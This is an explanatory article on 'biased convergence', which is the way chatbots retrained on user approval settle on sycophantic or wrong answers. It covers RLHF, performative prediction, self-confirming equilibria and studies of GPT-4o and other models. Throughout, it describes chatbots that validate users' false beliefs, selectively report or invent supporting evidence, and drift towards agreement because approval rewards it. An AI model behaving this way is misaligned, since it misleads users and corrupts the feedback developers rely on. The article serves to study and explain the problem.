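# Biased convergence in dialogue systems trained on reward

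## What is biased convergence in a dialogue system?

Biased convergence is a failure in which a dialogue system, trained repeatedly on its users' feedback, settles on a kind of answer determined by early opinions, early outputs or uneven feedback rather than by evidence. A developer trains a chatbot to produce replies that people approve of, releases it, collects their reactions and trains it again. Meanwhile, the replies change what those people believe and like, so the next round of reactions partly reflects the chatbot's own earlier output. After enough rounds, the system may reach a point where the chatbot gives the same kind of answer, users keep rewarding it, and more training changes almost nothing.

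### How approval becomes a training signal

The core of a chatbot is its policy, the rule that maps a conversation to a reply. In current systems the policy is a large language model, a program that generates text and can give many different replies to the same message, some more likely than others. Training on approval changes how likely each reply is. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It first trains a model to imitate good responses. The model then writes new responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them with a set of reward signals and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely.

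Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to produce such ratings. Annotators read two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. They cannot read every reply that training will generate, so the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will approve of a reply and expresses the prediction as a score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

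P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two replies with equal scores are each chosen half the time, while a reply that scores one point higher than the other is chosen about 73% of the time. The developer then optimises the policy against the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the policy's original behaviour.

The reward model's scores reproduce any bias in the annotators' choices. Suppose annotators choose between two equally good replies and, 73% of the time, pick the one that agrees with the user. The reward model will give agreement a bonus of one point, and optimisation will push the policy towards agreeing with users.

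A developer can also learn from users directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe doing this at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot could leave a heart on a reply, though only about 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the probability of a heart, then optimised a chatbot for that prediction alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts drew 28% more of them in live tests. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Unlike annotators, who work from written guidelines, users rate answers to their own questions, at the end of conversations that may already have changed their minds.

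Both routes can produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating a user's stated view regardless of its truth. Researchers differ on what counts as sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false view. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, count active affirmation of any view. They note that others have measured support for a user's politics or approval of how a user behaved in a quarrel.

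People tend to reward sycophantic replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated them about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

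### One suspicion, three loops

Suppose a user mildly and wrongly suspects that the flu shot is dangerous (adapted from an example in Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' 2026 paper, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*). Her suspicion enters three feedback loops, which run at very different speeds.

The fastest feedback loop is the conversation itself. Suppose a user types that she is having doubts about a vaccine. The chatbot could truthfully mention a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, or a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. A sycophantic chatbot mentions only the allergic reaction. She treats the report as news about the world, unaware that her own message determined which news she would get. Her next message is more suspicious, and the chatbot then validates that stronger suspicion. For this to happen, the chatbot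 only has to validate whatever she last wrote. It needs no plan to persuade her, and the model itself does not change.

Her ratings drive a slower loop, in which the developer adds her thumbs-up to other users' reactions in the data for a later version. In its account, OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year and acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, it admitted to having focused too much on short-term feedback. The thumbs-up reflects how a reply struck her after a whole conversation of similar replies, and nothing in the data separates the quality of the reply from the effect of the conversation. The next model will agree slightly more with her, and with everyone else, than the last one did.

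In the slowest feedback loop, exposure to chatbots changes what large numbers of people like. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then assigned the partner at random. After talking for five minutes, 70.1% of those assigned a chatbot chose a chatbot for next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned a human. The effect held even among people who had first asked for a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily. The share who would take a personal matter to an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would take it to a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. These preferences barely changed among participants told to discuss impersonal topics, so the passage of a month does not explain the shift.

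Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people that isolates the change in users even more clearly. Participants with a sycophantic chatbot felt more and more understood by it as the sessions went on, although the chat history was blank at the start of every conversation. The software was the same in the third week as in the first, so the change was in the people. (The feeling also grew with a neutral chatbot, from a lower start and less steeply.)

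Both studies relied on what people said they felt or preferred, and neither used the changed preferences in a new round of training. They therefore support only one step in the loop, in which exposure changes preferences. Beliefs may be reinforced in a similar way. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that learn beliefs from users, repeat them to users, and then learn them again in a reinforced form.

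### The working definition

A dialogue system shows biased convergence when it passes three tests:

1. Its outputs influence the feedback that later judges them.
2. Further optimisation changes little.
3. The point where it comes to rest depends on something other than the evidence.

The feedback requirement excludes much ordinary training, such as practising arithmetic against an answer key that the model cannot alter. A chatbot can influence its judges, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) lists chatbots and AI assistants with election polls, credit scores and traffic estimates as systems that influence their own data.

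A process that passes the test about further optimisation has reached a fixed point, a state of system and users that another round of optimisation leaves unchanged. Hardt calls a model in this position "performatively stable". Not every feedback loop reaches a fixed point. For example, drivers who follow a traffic forecast jam the recommended road and so make the forecast wrong. According to the summary of the theory in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model under certain assumptions and can diverge if any one of them fails. A chatbot that grows more extreme with each update has not converged, although its behaviour is still a problem.

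Dependence on something other than evidence is the hardest of the three to establish, because a loop can also settle on a right answer for good reasons. One check is to hold the evidence constant and vary everything else, including the user's opening opinion, the chatbot's first replies, and the mix of people who leave ratings. If the loop then settles on a different answer, the evidence did not determine it. Another check is to vary the evidence and see whether the loop still settles on the same answer.

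### One wrong resting point, or several

Two different processes fit this definition. In one, the system always settles at the same wrong point, whatever the opening opinion or the early version of the chatbot, because the feedback is biased in the same direction in every round.

Hardt's results show how this can happen, though he presents them as good news. He proves that, with suitable constraints on the size of the predictions, retraining settles in the direction of the stable signal, the part of the feedback that does not depend on the model's previous outputs, regardless of where it started. If clicks on a platform depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on the item's quality, repeated optimisation will eventually rank items by quality. But the proof does not require the stable signal to be true. If people consistently like agreement, whatever a chatbot has told them before, that preference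 is itself a stable signal, and retraining will converge on it.

The other process has several possible resting points, and its history determines which one it reaches. This is path dependence, which Shi and colleagues define as the influence of previous experiences or choices on future choices. A path-dependent user's beliefs or preferences depend on the sequence of outputs she has already seen. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, an undecided user who talks to a fully sycophantic chatbot becomes certain of whichever opinion she happened to voice first.

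Preferences can work the same way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical man, Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he later comes to believe in it. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want the system always to show it to him, even if he later stopped believing. A system that optimises for Bob's initial preferences will therefore withhold the content if he starts as a non-believer and show it if he starts as a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Either policy is self-confirming because its own data and rewards appear to justify it, though an untried alternative may be better.

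A developer who suspects that the answer depends on the system's training history can restart training from a different point and see whether the answer changes. If training can settle on only one answer and that answer is wrong, this check is falsely reassuring, because every run reaches the same wrong answer.

The processes can also combine. Ratings from many people may push a model toward one policy of agreeing with the user, and under that policy each conversation can settle on any of several conclusions. The woman with doubts about the flu shot and a neighbour with the opposite hunch could use the same model and each become certain they were right.

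### What truth-seeking requires

A process is truth-seeking when its answers follow the evidence, whatever the user first believed. After seeing the same studies, the two neighbours should hold similar views, and different studies should have led both of them to a different view. Giving a correct answer is not enough, because a chatbot that validates a user who happens to be right would have validated the opposite view just as readily. True statements, such as the report of the allergic reaction, are not enough either.

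Agreement between user and system is no evidence of truth-seeking. A supportive reply is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the chatbot was more likely to give it if the claim were true than if it were false. In Chandra and colleagues' model, an impartial chatbot reports a random piece of news, which supports a claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. One supportive reply should move an undecided user from 50% to 60%. If the chatbot instead validates her on half of its turns no matter what, inventing support when necessary, supportive replies arrive with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, and one of them should move her only to about 53%. If the chatbot always validates her, she should stay at 50%. A user who believes that the chatbot is impartial moves to 60% after one supportive reply in all three cases. For comparison,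 Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement that put the rate of sycophancy in leading models at 50% to 70%.

Users' endorsement of what the model wrote doesn't give the developer independent evidence either. Qiu and colleagues point out that people treat a chatbot as an independent third party, while developers treat human preference data as independent of the chatbot. Both assumptions are wrong once the model is trained on the preferences of users it has influenced. Each side receives its own earlier opinion back from the other and counts it as further evidence, so both can become more confident without learning anything new about the world.

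### Other names for the same problem

"Biased convergence" is a descriptive phrase, not a standard term. Machine-learning theorists call the general case performative prediction, and Hardt traces related ideas back almost a century to work on economic forecasting. Carroll and colleagues write about changing and influenceable reward functions. Chandra and colleagues use "delusional spiraling" for cases where a user ends up dangerously confident in an outlandish belief. Yao's conceptual paper *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (2026) uses "alignment drift" for replies that depend increasingly on past interaction and less on the current message, while the user feels better served. Cognitive scientists study the effects on users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment with 557 recruits that compares confirming with disconfirming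 feedback in a rule-discovery task.

Qiu and colleagues use the term "lock-in" and compare it most closely to the echo chambers of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media and video platforms. Their term is narrower than biased convergence in one way: it requires that alternative beliefs dwindle across a population. A sycophantic chatbot could leave a population as divided as before, with each member more certain. Qiu and colleagues do consider models that developers tailor to each user, but expect tailoring merely to replace one collective echo chamber with many small ones.

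## When does repeated retraining settle on the wrong answer?

The standard theory of these loops is performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the theory its present form. In one of its examples, a bank judges a loan applicant risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining on the newest data. The theory gives conditions under which retraining settles and shows that it can settle on a bad model.

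### Stable models and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, written D(θ), which gives the data that a developer will collect after releasing a model with parameters θ (the model's adjustable numbers). Let Risk(θ′, D(θ)) be the average loss, or error, of a model θ′ on the data that model θ produces. Retraining, which they call repeated risk minimisation, follows this rule:

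θ_next = the θ′ that makes Risk(θ′, D(θ)) smallest.

A model is performatively stable if the rule returns the same model, which means no other model has a smaller loss on D(θ). A model is performatively optimal if it minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), which evaluates each candidate on the data that candidate would produce. A developer can check stability by retraining once. Checking optimality is much harder, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, because it requires knowing how people would respond to every other model.

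Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point above 50 in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the true chance of heads. A forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps correcting the forecast to match the results will announce 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and will approach 75%. That forecast is stable because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. However, the optimal forecast is about 83%. It overstates the true chance but raises it to about 77%, and because a more biased coin is easier to predict, the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

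A performatively optimal model isn't necessarily truthful. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways to reduce a model's loss. Learning fits the model better to the current data, while steering moves people towards behaviour that gives the model a lower loss. A chatbot that led its users to approve of every answer would have a very low loss, even if some of its answers were false.

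### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the feedback is weak enough. Three quantities determine what counts as weak:

- ε is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit.
- β is how strongly a change in the data can change the slope of the loss.
- γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of the best model.

If ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models to at most ρ times what it was. With ρ = 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds. Every starting point therefore leads to the same stable model, and convergence is biased only if that model is wrong.

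Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is one half or more, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists because the outcome jumps at one half. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell an argument from the 1950s that if the outcome responds to the forecast without a jump, at least one forecast can come true. If you plot the outcome against the forecast on a square, an unbroken curve from the left side to the right side has to meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome agree. The curve may meet the diagonal several times, and then the starting point can determine which stable forecast retraining reaches.

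The convergence theorem applies only loosely to chatbots. A large language model's loss does not have the simple bowl shape that the proof requires. The distribution map also depends only on the current model. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But real users remember earlier models, and changing preferences can create several fixed points.

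### A stable model can be the worst one

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which repeated retraining converges to the worst model available. In a version with simple numbers, a developer chooses θ between −1 and 1, people respond with z = 0.75θ, and the developer's payoff is θz − θ²/2.

At θ = 1 the payoff is 0.25. The developer sees z = 0.75 in the data and calculates that θ = 0.75 would raise the payoff to 0.28. But after the release z falls to 0.56, and the payoff drops to 0.14. Every later update also looks like an improvement on the current data but lowers the payoff after release, so θ and the payoff both approach zero, which is the lowest possible payoff.

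Perdomo and colleagues had earlier proved a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be. Miller and colleagues point out that this limit is often too loose to help. In this example, it places the two within 1.5 of each other, but every model is within 1 of the stable one, so the limit doesn't rule out any model.

Accurate predictions do not solve the problem either. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a model's forecasts can match average outcomes perfectly, even within every group of people, while the model has the highest possible loss. Suppose an event always happens with exactly the probability that the model announces. Every forecast is then accurate on average. A forecast of 100% is never wrong, but a forecast of 50% has the highest loss because it makes each person's outcome a coin toss.

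In these examples a bad model is one with a high loss. For a chatbot trained on approval, the loss only measures how well the developer has predicted approval, so it can be low even if users approve of false answers. To partly address this problem, Hardt separates the approval that the model caused from the approval that it did not.

### Deriving the retraining rule

Suppose a developer gives every possible answer a score f, which is the approval that the developer expects it to receive. The chatbot gives high-scoring answers more often and more confidently, and this exposure changes how much people approve of them. (Hardt's own example is a video platform, where a high predicted watch time leads the platform to display a video prominently, which raises the actual watch time.) Hardt assumes that

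average approval = s + b f,

where s is the stable signal and b is the feedback strength. The developer then looks for the new score, a, that minimises the average of (a − approval)² + d a². The second term is a penalty on large predictions, and the developer chooses its size, d. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The average of (a − approval)² equals (a − s − b f)² plus the random variation in approval, which does not depend on a.
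2. The developer therefore needs to minimise (a − s − b f)² + d a².
3. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so 2(a − s − b f) + 2d a = 0.
4. Solving for a gives the retraining rule, f_next = (s + b f)/(1 + d).

At a fixed point, f_next = f, so f(1 + d) = s + b f, which gives f = s/(1 + d − b). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from this point by b/(1 + d), so retraining converges from any starting score exactly when |b| < 1 + d.

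Without a penalty, the score's remaining distance to its final value halves every round when b = 0.5. When b = 1, the score grows by s every round without limit, and when b is above 1, the growth accelerates. When b is negative, as with traffic forecasts, the score rises and falls in alternate rounds.

The formula also shows how feedback inflates a score. With d = 0, the fixed point s/(1 − b) is the sum s + bs + b²s + …. The developer counts the same stable signal again in every round. At b = 0.8, the final score is five times that signal.

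Hardt shows that the same rule, without the penalty, also holds when approval is a yes-or-no reaction, such as a thumbs-up, rather than a number on a scale. The result assumes that s + b f is the log-odds of approval and that the developer trains with the usual loss for yes-or-no data. The function σ in the reward-model formula converts log-odds to a probability, so a score of 1 means 73% approval.

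### A true answer and an agreeable one

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose users ask whether the flu shot is dangerous, and a chatbot can give either a true answer or an agreeable false one. The true answer has s = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The false answer has s = 0.3 and b = 0.8, so people like it less at first, but exposure increases their approval more. Both answers start with a score of zero, and there is no penalty.

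| Round | True answer | Agreeable false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Fixed point | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The true answer leads for four rounds, so a developer comparing the scores during that time would see nothing wrong. The false answer overtakes it in round five and settles well ahead. If the scores are log-odds, 73% of users end up approving of the true answer and 82% of the false one. Starting from different scores would lead to the same two fixed points.

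With a penalty of d = 1, the true answer settles at 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 and the false one at 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, so the true answer ranks higher again. The penalty reduces the scores that feed into the next round, which lowers the false answer's score more because that answer gains more from feedback. In this example, any penalty above 0.25 puts the true answer ahead. A smaller one narrows the false answer's lead without removing it.

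### What Hardt's theorem guarantees

Hardt has good reason to be optimistic about retraining. If b is the same for every answer, each answer's score at the fixed point is its stable signal divided by the same number, 1 + d − b. The answers therefore end up ranked by stable signal, however small that signal is compared with the model's influence. This holds for feedback of any strength, provided that the penalty d is larger than b − 1. Hardt also proves a version without a penalty, in which the developer rescales all the scores to a fixed overall size after each round. With uniform positive feedback of any strength, the ranking still converges to the ranking by stable signal, unless the starting point is exactly opposite to that signal. Earlier theorems on retraining mostly covered weak feedback.

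Convergence can be slow, however. On a platform where clicks depend 90% on the display ranking, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so reducing the error tenfold takes 22 rounds. At five updates a year, the pace of GPT-4o's first year, that would take more than four years.

Keeping old training data slows convergence further. Hardt analyses language models that train partly on fresh, high-quality data and partly on text written by earlier versions of the model. Suppose 10% of each new batch is fresh. If the developer discards old batches, the error again shrinks by a tenth each round. If the developer adds every batch to a growing pool, which Hardt considers closer to normal practice, the error eventually falls in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1. Each tenfold reduction then takes ten billion times as many rounds. With no fresh data, the model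 stays exactly where it started. In the last two cases, early outputs would keep shaping the model for as long as it was used.

The first of the theorem's two important limits is that feedback may be uneven. Hardt also analyzes this case and notes that the resting point may then no longer align with the stable signal, as happens in the flu-shot example. There is some reason to expect uneven feedback in chatbots. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives no value for b, but people's sense that the chatbot understood them grew faster with the sycophantic version, so exposure may increase the appeal of agreeable replies more than that of neutral ones.

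The other limit is that the stable signal may reflect popular taste rather than truth. If the false answer has s = 0.5, the true answer has s = 0.3, and both have b = 0.5, they settle at 1.0 and 0.6 without a penalty, and no penalty will put the true answer ahead.

The penalty can also do harm. If we exchange the labels in the original example, the answer with s = 0.3 and b = 0.8 is true but unfamiliar, and people come to appreciate it as the chatbot explains it. The answer with s = 0.5 and b = 0.5 is a popular myth. Retraining without a penalty now ranks the true answer first, but a penalty of d = 1 ranks the myth first. The penalty favours the reactions people had before the chatbot influenced them, so it helps the truth only if those reactions followed the evidence better than the later ones did. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative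 Prediction*, warn of a related problem in the broader theory, where a developer who strengthens such a penalty just to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

### Estimating the feedback strength

A developer will not usually know b in advance, but Hardt shows how to calculate it from two successive retrainings. Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be an answer's scores before the first retraining, after it and after the second. Subtracting the retraining rule for one round from the rule for the next removes s and leaves

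f₂ − f₁ = (b/(1 + d)) × (f₁ − f₀).

So b is (1 + d) times the ratio of the second change to the first, and s = (1 + d)f₂ − b f₁. In the unpenalised example, the false answer's scores are 0, 0.30 and 0.54. The changes are 0.30 and 0.24, so b = 0.8 and s = 0.54 − 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.30. The same calculation gives b = 0.5 for the true answer. After two rounds, the true answer still leads by 0.75 to 0.54, but the developer could already predict that it would eventually lose. The method works even when retraining will not converge, and if feedback is uneven, the developer can apply the method to each answer separately.

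This estimate requires s and b to stay constant from one retraining to the next. If a news story raises the false answer's stable signal from 0.30 to 0.36 before the second retraining, the second score is 0.60, both changes are 0.30, and the estimate of b is 1. The developer would wrongly conclude that the score will keep rising forever. Ratings are also noisy, and the noise matters more as the scores approach their fixed point, because the changes between rounds become tiny. Even a perfect estimate would measure only how much influence the chatbot has, not whether that influence is misleading anyone.

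In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study outside changes of this kind with a model in which a share α of the data comes from sources that the system cannot influence, and the rest responds to the system as before. The condition for retraining to keep up with the stable point becomes (1 − α)ρ < 1, so if half of the data is independent, retraining can tolerate twice as much feedback. But the stable point may now move as the world changes, and if it moves quickly, retraining on the latest data will lag behind. A truth-seeking process needs the stable point to move when the evidence changes, but movement is less desirable when the outside data merely record a change in fashion.

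### Strong feedback and mixtures of models

Outside Hardt's model, strong feedback can make a stable model hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists doubt that any fast general method exists. The problem is just as hard when the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly to the model. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the number of retraining rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters, however the developer chooses which model to try next.

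This doesn't contradict Hardt, whose basic model assumes that feedback on each answer depends only on that answer's own score and that scores can take any value. In the hard cases, the parameters have a limited range and the response to each one can depend on many others. It isn't clear which is closer to a real chatbot, where praise for one answer could easily affect what people think of another.

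In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the difficulty by keeping every version of the model and picking one at random for each prediction. This mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. They proved that the mixture becomes stable if its versions come from a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average loss gradually becomes as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. Many common training methods are no-regret if the loss is suitably bowl-shaped, and the proof makes no assumption about how people respond. In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, a developer who starts from 0 and retrains on all past data, not only the latest, gets 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, approaching 0.5.

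The method requires many releases. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, the same two researchers reduced the number to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision, and showed that no method can do much better in the worst case when high precision is required. That many releases may be practical for a small model, but a language model can have billions of parameters. If ρ is 1 or less, the developer can average the parameters of the mixture they construct to get one stable model.

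Farina and Perdomo note that a stable mixture isn't necessarily optimal either, although stability and optimality coincide in some cases, including the alternating example. In the unpenalised flu-shot example, the scores that rank the false answer first are already stable, so randomising would give the developer no reason to abandon them.

The guarantee also weakens for systems that act over several steps, such as a chatbot whose reply affects what the user says next. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that developers can always find a mixture that is locally stable, which roughly means that small changes to the policy bring no gain. A mixture is globally stable only if no other policy would do better in the environments the mixture creates. Mandal constructs a case where one mixture is exactly locally stable, but every mixture falls short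 of global stability by a fixed amount. A developer who tried only small changes could stop at such a locally stable mixture even though a very different policy would get more reward from the same users.

Other companies' models can add to the feedback. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) uses a single number to summarise how strongly models that retrain at the same time affect their own and one another's data. If that number is below 1, the whole group converges to one stable equilibrium from any starting point. A developer could measure weak feedback from its own chatbot and still lose that guarantee because rival chatbots are influencing the same users.

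## Why does the system's own data not expose the mistake?

The reactions collected from a chatbot's users may never expose a wrong answer if that answer helps to produce those reactions. This can happen even when a company retrains the chatbot several times a year and collects an enormous number of reactions.

### Three ways an answer can confirm itself

The simplest reason is that nobody tries the alternative. If a chatbot validates every doubt about the flu shot, its developer collects no ratings of corrections and cannot learn how users would have received them. An answer can also change the facts it describes. A report that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by leading customers to withdraw their money. Finally, answers can change the person who judges them. A user who has heard for a month that the flu shot is dangerous may sincerely approve of the next warning.

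A chatbot's answer to a factual question cannot change the facts, such as how often the flu shot causes a severe reaction. A false answer can therefore seem confirmed only because the system has not tried the alternatives or because its answers have changed the people who judge them. But someone who asks whether her marriage is over, or whether her business will fail, may act on the answer and make it true.

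A developer who looks only at ratings can't easily tell whether the users' judgment has changed or the facts have. The developer predicts approval, and approval has changed. At the fixed point of Hardt's model without a penalty, predicted approval matches the approval users give, so the ratings show no error. The error appears only when someone compares the answer with data on vaccines.

### When nobody tries the alternative

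Statisticians study untried alternatives as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. To gather information about the others, the gambler must give up plays on the machine that currently looks best. A greedy learner never does this, because it always picks the option with the highest average so far.

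Suppose a chatbot can either agree with a mistaken user or correct her. The developer knows from long experience that agreement earns approval 60% of the time. Correction would earn it 70% of the time, but the developer doesn't know this and tries it only three times. The chance that it succeeds at most once is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216.

In those cases, correction averages 0% or 33%, so a greedy learner returns to agreement. It never tries correction again, so its low estimate of correction never changes. Agreement keeps earning 60%, as expected. More than one developer in five would end up with the worse option, and each would have records that seem to justify it.

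A learner can still abandon correction after the first three trials. If two of the three succeeded, it will keep correcting, but a failure on the fourth cuts the average to 50%. A learner that recalculates after every reply and drops correction as soon as its average falls below 60% will eventually abandon the better option about 57% of the time. Compulsory trials help a great deal. After 30 of them, the chance that correction looks worse than agreement is about 8%, and after 100 it is about 1%.

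The mistake can persist even when the policy isn't greedy. In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild studied a seller who can choose among a few prices but doesn't know how well the product will sell at each. He showed that even a seller who follows the best possible long-run policy may never learn the truth, a result known as incomplete learning. Experiments cost money, and after enough bad luck the expected gain from another one no longer covers the cost.

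Game theorists call this kind of resting point a self-confirming equilibrium. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, credits the idea to Battigalli in 1987 and, independently, to Fudenberg and Levine in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player chooses the best action given her beliefs, and the feedback from her own play gives her no reason to reject them. A chatbot that always agrees, combined with an estimate that correction earns 33%, meets both conditions. The estimate is wrong, but the chatbot never corrects users, so its data cannot contradict the estimate. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs "superstitions".

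The concept also helps explain why bad policies last. In *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022) point out that if there are no switching costs, a policy persists only because the policymaker's goals and beliefs do.

A language model samples its replies, so it isn't strictly greedy and will occasionally correct a user even when agreement is much more likely. But few of those corrections will get a rating. If one reply in 100 were a correction and one reply in 1,000 got a rating, about the rate of hearts at Meta, the developer would need 100,000 replies on average to get one rated correction. The reward model also scores replies that nobody has rated, but it extrapolates those scores from the replies that people did rate.

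More informative feedback reduces the problem. Formenti proves that it shrinks the set of self-confirming outcomes in a version of the equilibrium where players distrust their own models. Asking annotators to compare two replies is more informative than asking for a thumbs-up on one, because it shows how people respond to an alternative. But the comparison helps only if the replies differ in the relevant way. If a model writes both replies and both agree with the user, the comparison doesn't show how people respond to being corrected.

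### When trying both options still misleads

A learner can also try everything and still go wrong, if it considers only explanations that exclude the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point for this situation. A strategy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- The strategy is the best one given the player's beliefs.
- Those beliefs are the closest fit to the data that the strategy produces, among the explanations that the player considers possible.

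Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when an explanation gives the true probabilities and grows as it predicts the data worse. The measure gives more weight to actions the player takes often. They proved that if such a player's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. When the player's explanations include the truth, the equilibrium is self-confirming.

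One of their examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The student's results vary at random, so a better performance usually follows a bad one, and a worse one usually follows a good one. The instructor doesn't consider chance and concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it. She uses both methods all the time, and the results keep appearing to confirm her conclusion.

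Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same idea to sycophancy. Their learner assumes that approval for agreement and approval for correction must add up to 100%, as if users rewarded either agreement or honesty but never both. If q is the share of replies that agree, the best-fitting estimate of approval for agreement is

θ = q × (true approval for agreement) + (1 − q) × (1 − true approval for correction).

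With the same approval rates as before, 0.6 and 0.7, this becomes θ = 0.3 + 0.3q. The learner prefers agreement when θ is above 0.5, which happens when q is above two-thirds. A chatbot that always agrees estimates that agreement earns 0.6 and correction 0.4, so it keeps agreeing, while one that always corrects estimates 0.3 for agreement and 0.7 for correction, so it keeps correcting. Both policies are self-confirming, and which one the learner settles on depends on where it starts.

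Exploration helps little. If a chatbot corrects users a fifth of the time and those corrections get 70% approval, it still estimates approval for correction at only 46%, because the far more numerous replies that agree dominate the fit. Ruling out sycophancy in this model requires approval above 50% for correction and below 50% for agreement, not just higher approval for correction than for agreement.

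This result depends entirely on the restriction, because a learner that could estimate the two approval rates separately would discover the advantage of correction from the same data. Real reward models can represent agreement and accuracy separately, but they may fail to distinguish them if the two rarely occur apart in the training examples.

Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. Without retraining the models, they had each one choose 50 times between a sycophantic and an honest reply, with its ten most recent choices and rewards in the prompt. They repeated this over a ten-by-ten grid of approval rates for the two kinds of reply. When honesty earned approval more than 50% of the time and sycophancy less than 50%, the models were almost always honest. When both earned approval more than 50% of the time, results varied widely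 between runs, and in some runs the model kept choosing sycophancy. When both earned it less than 50% of the time, the models switched between the two most often.

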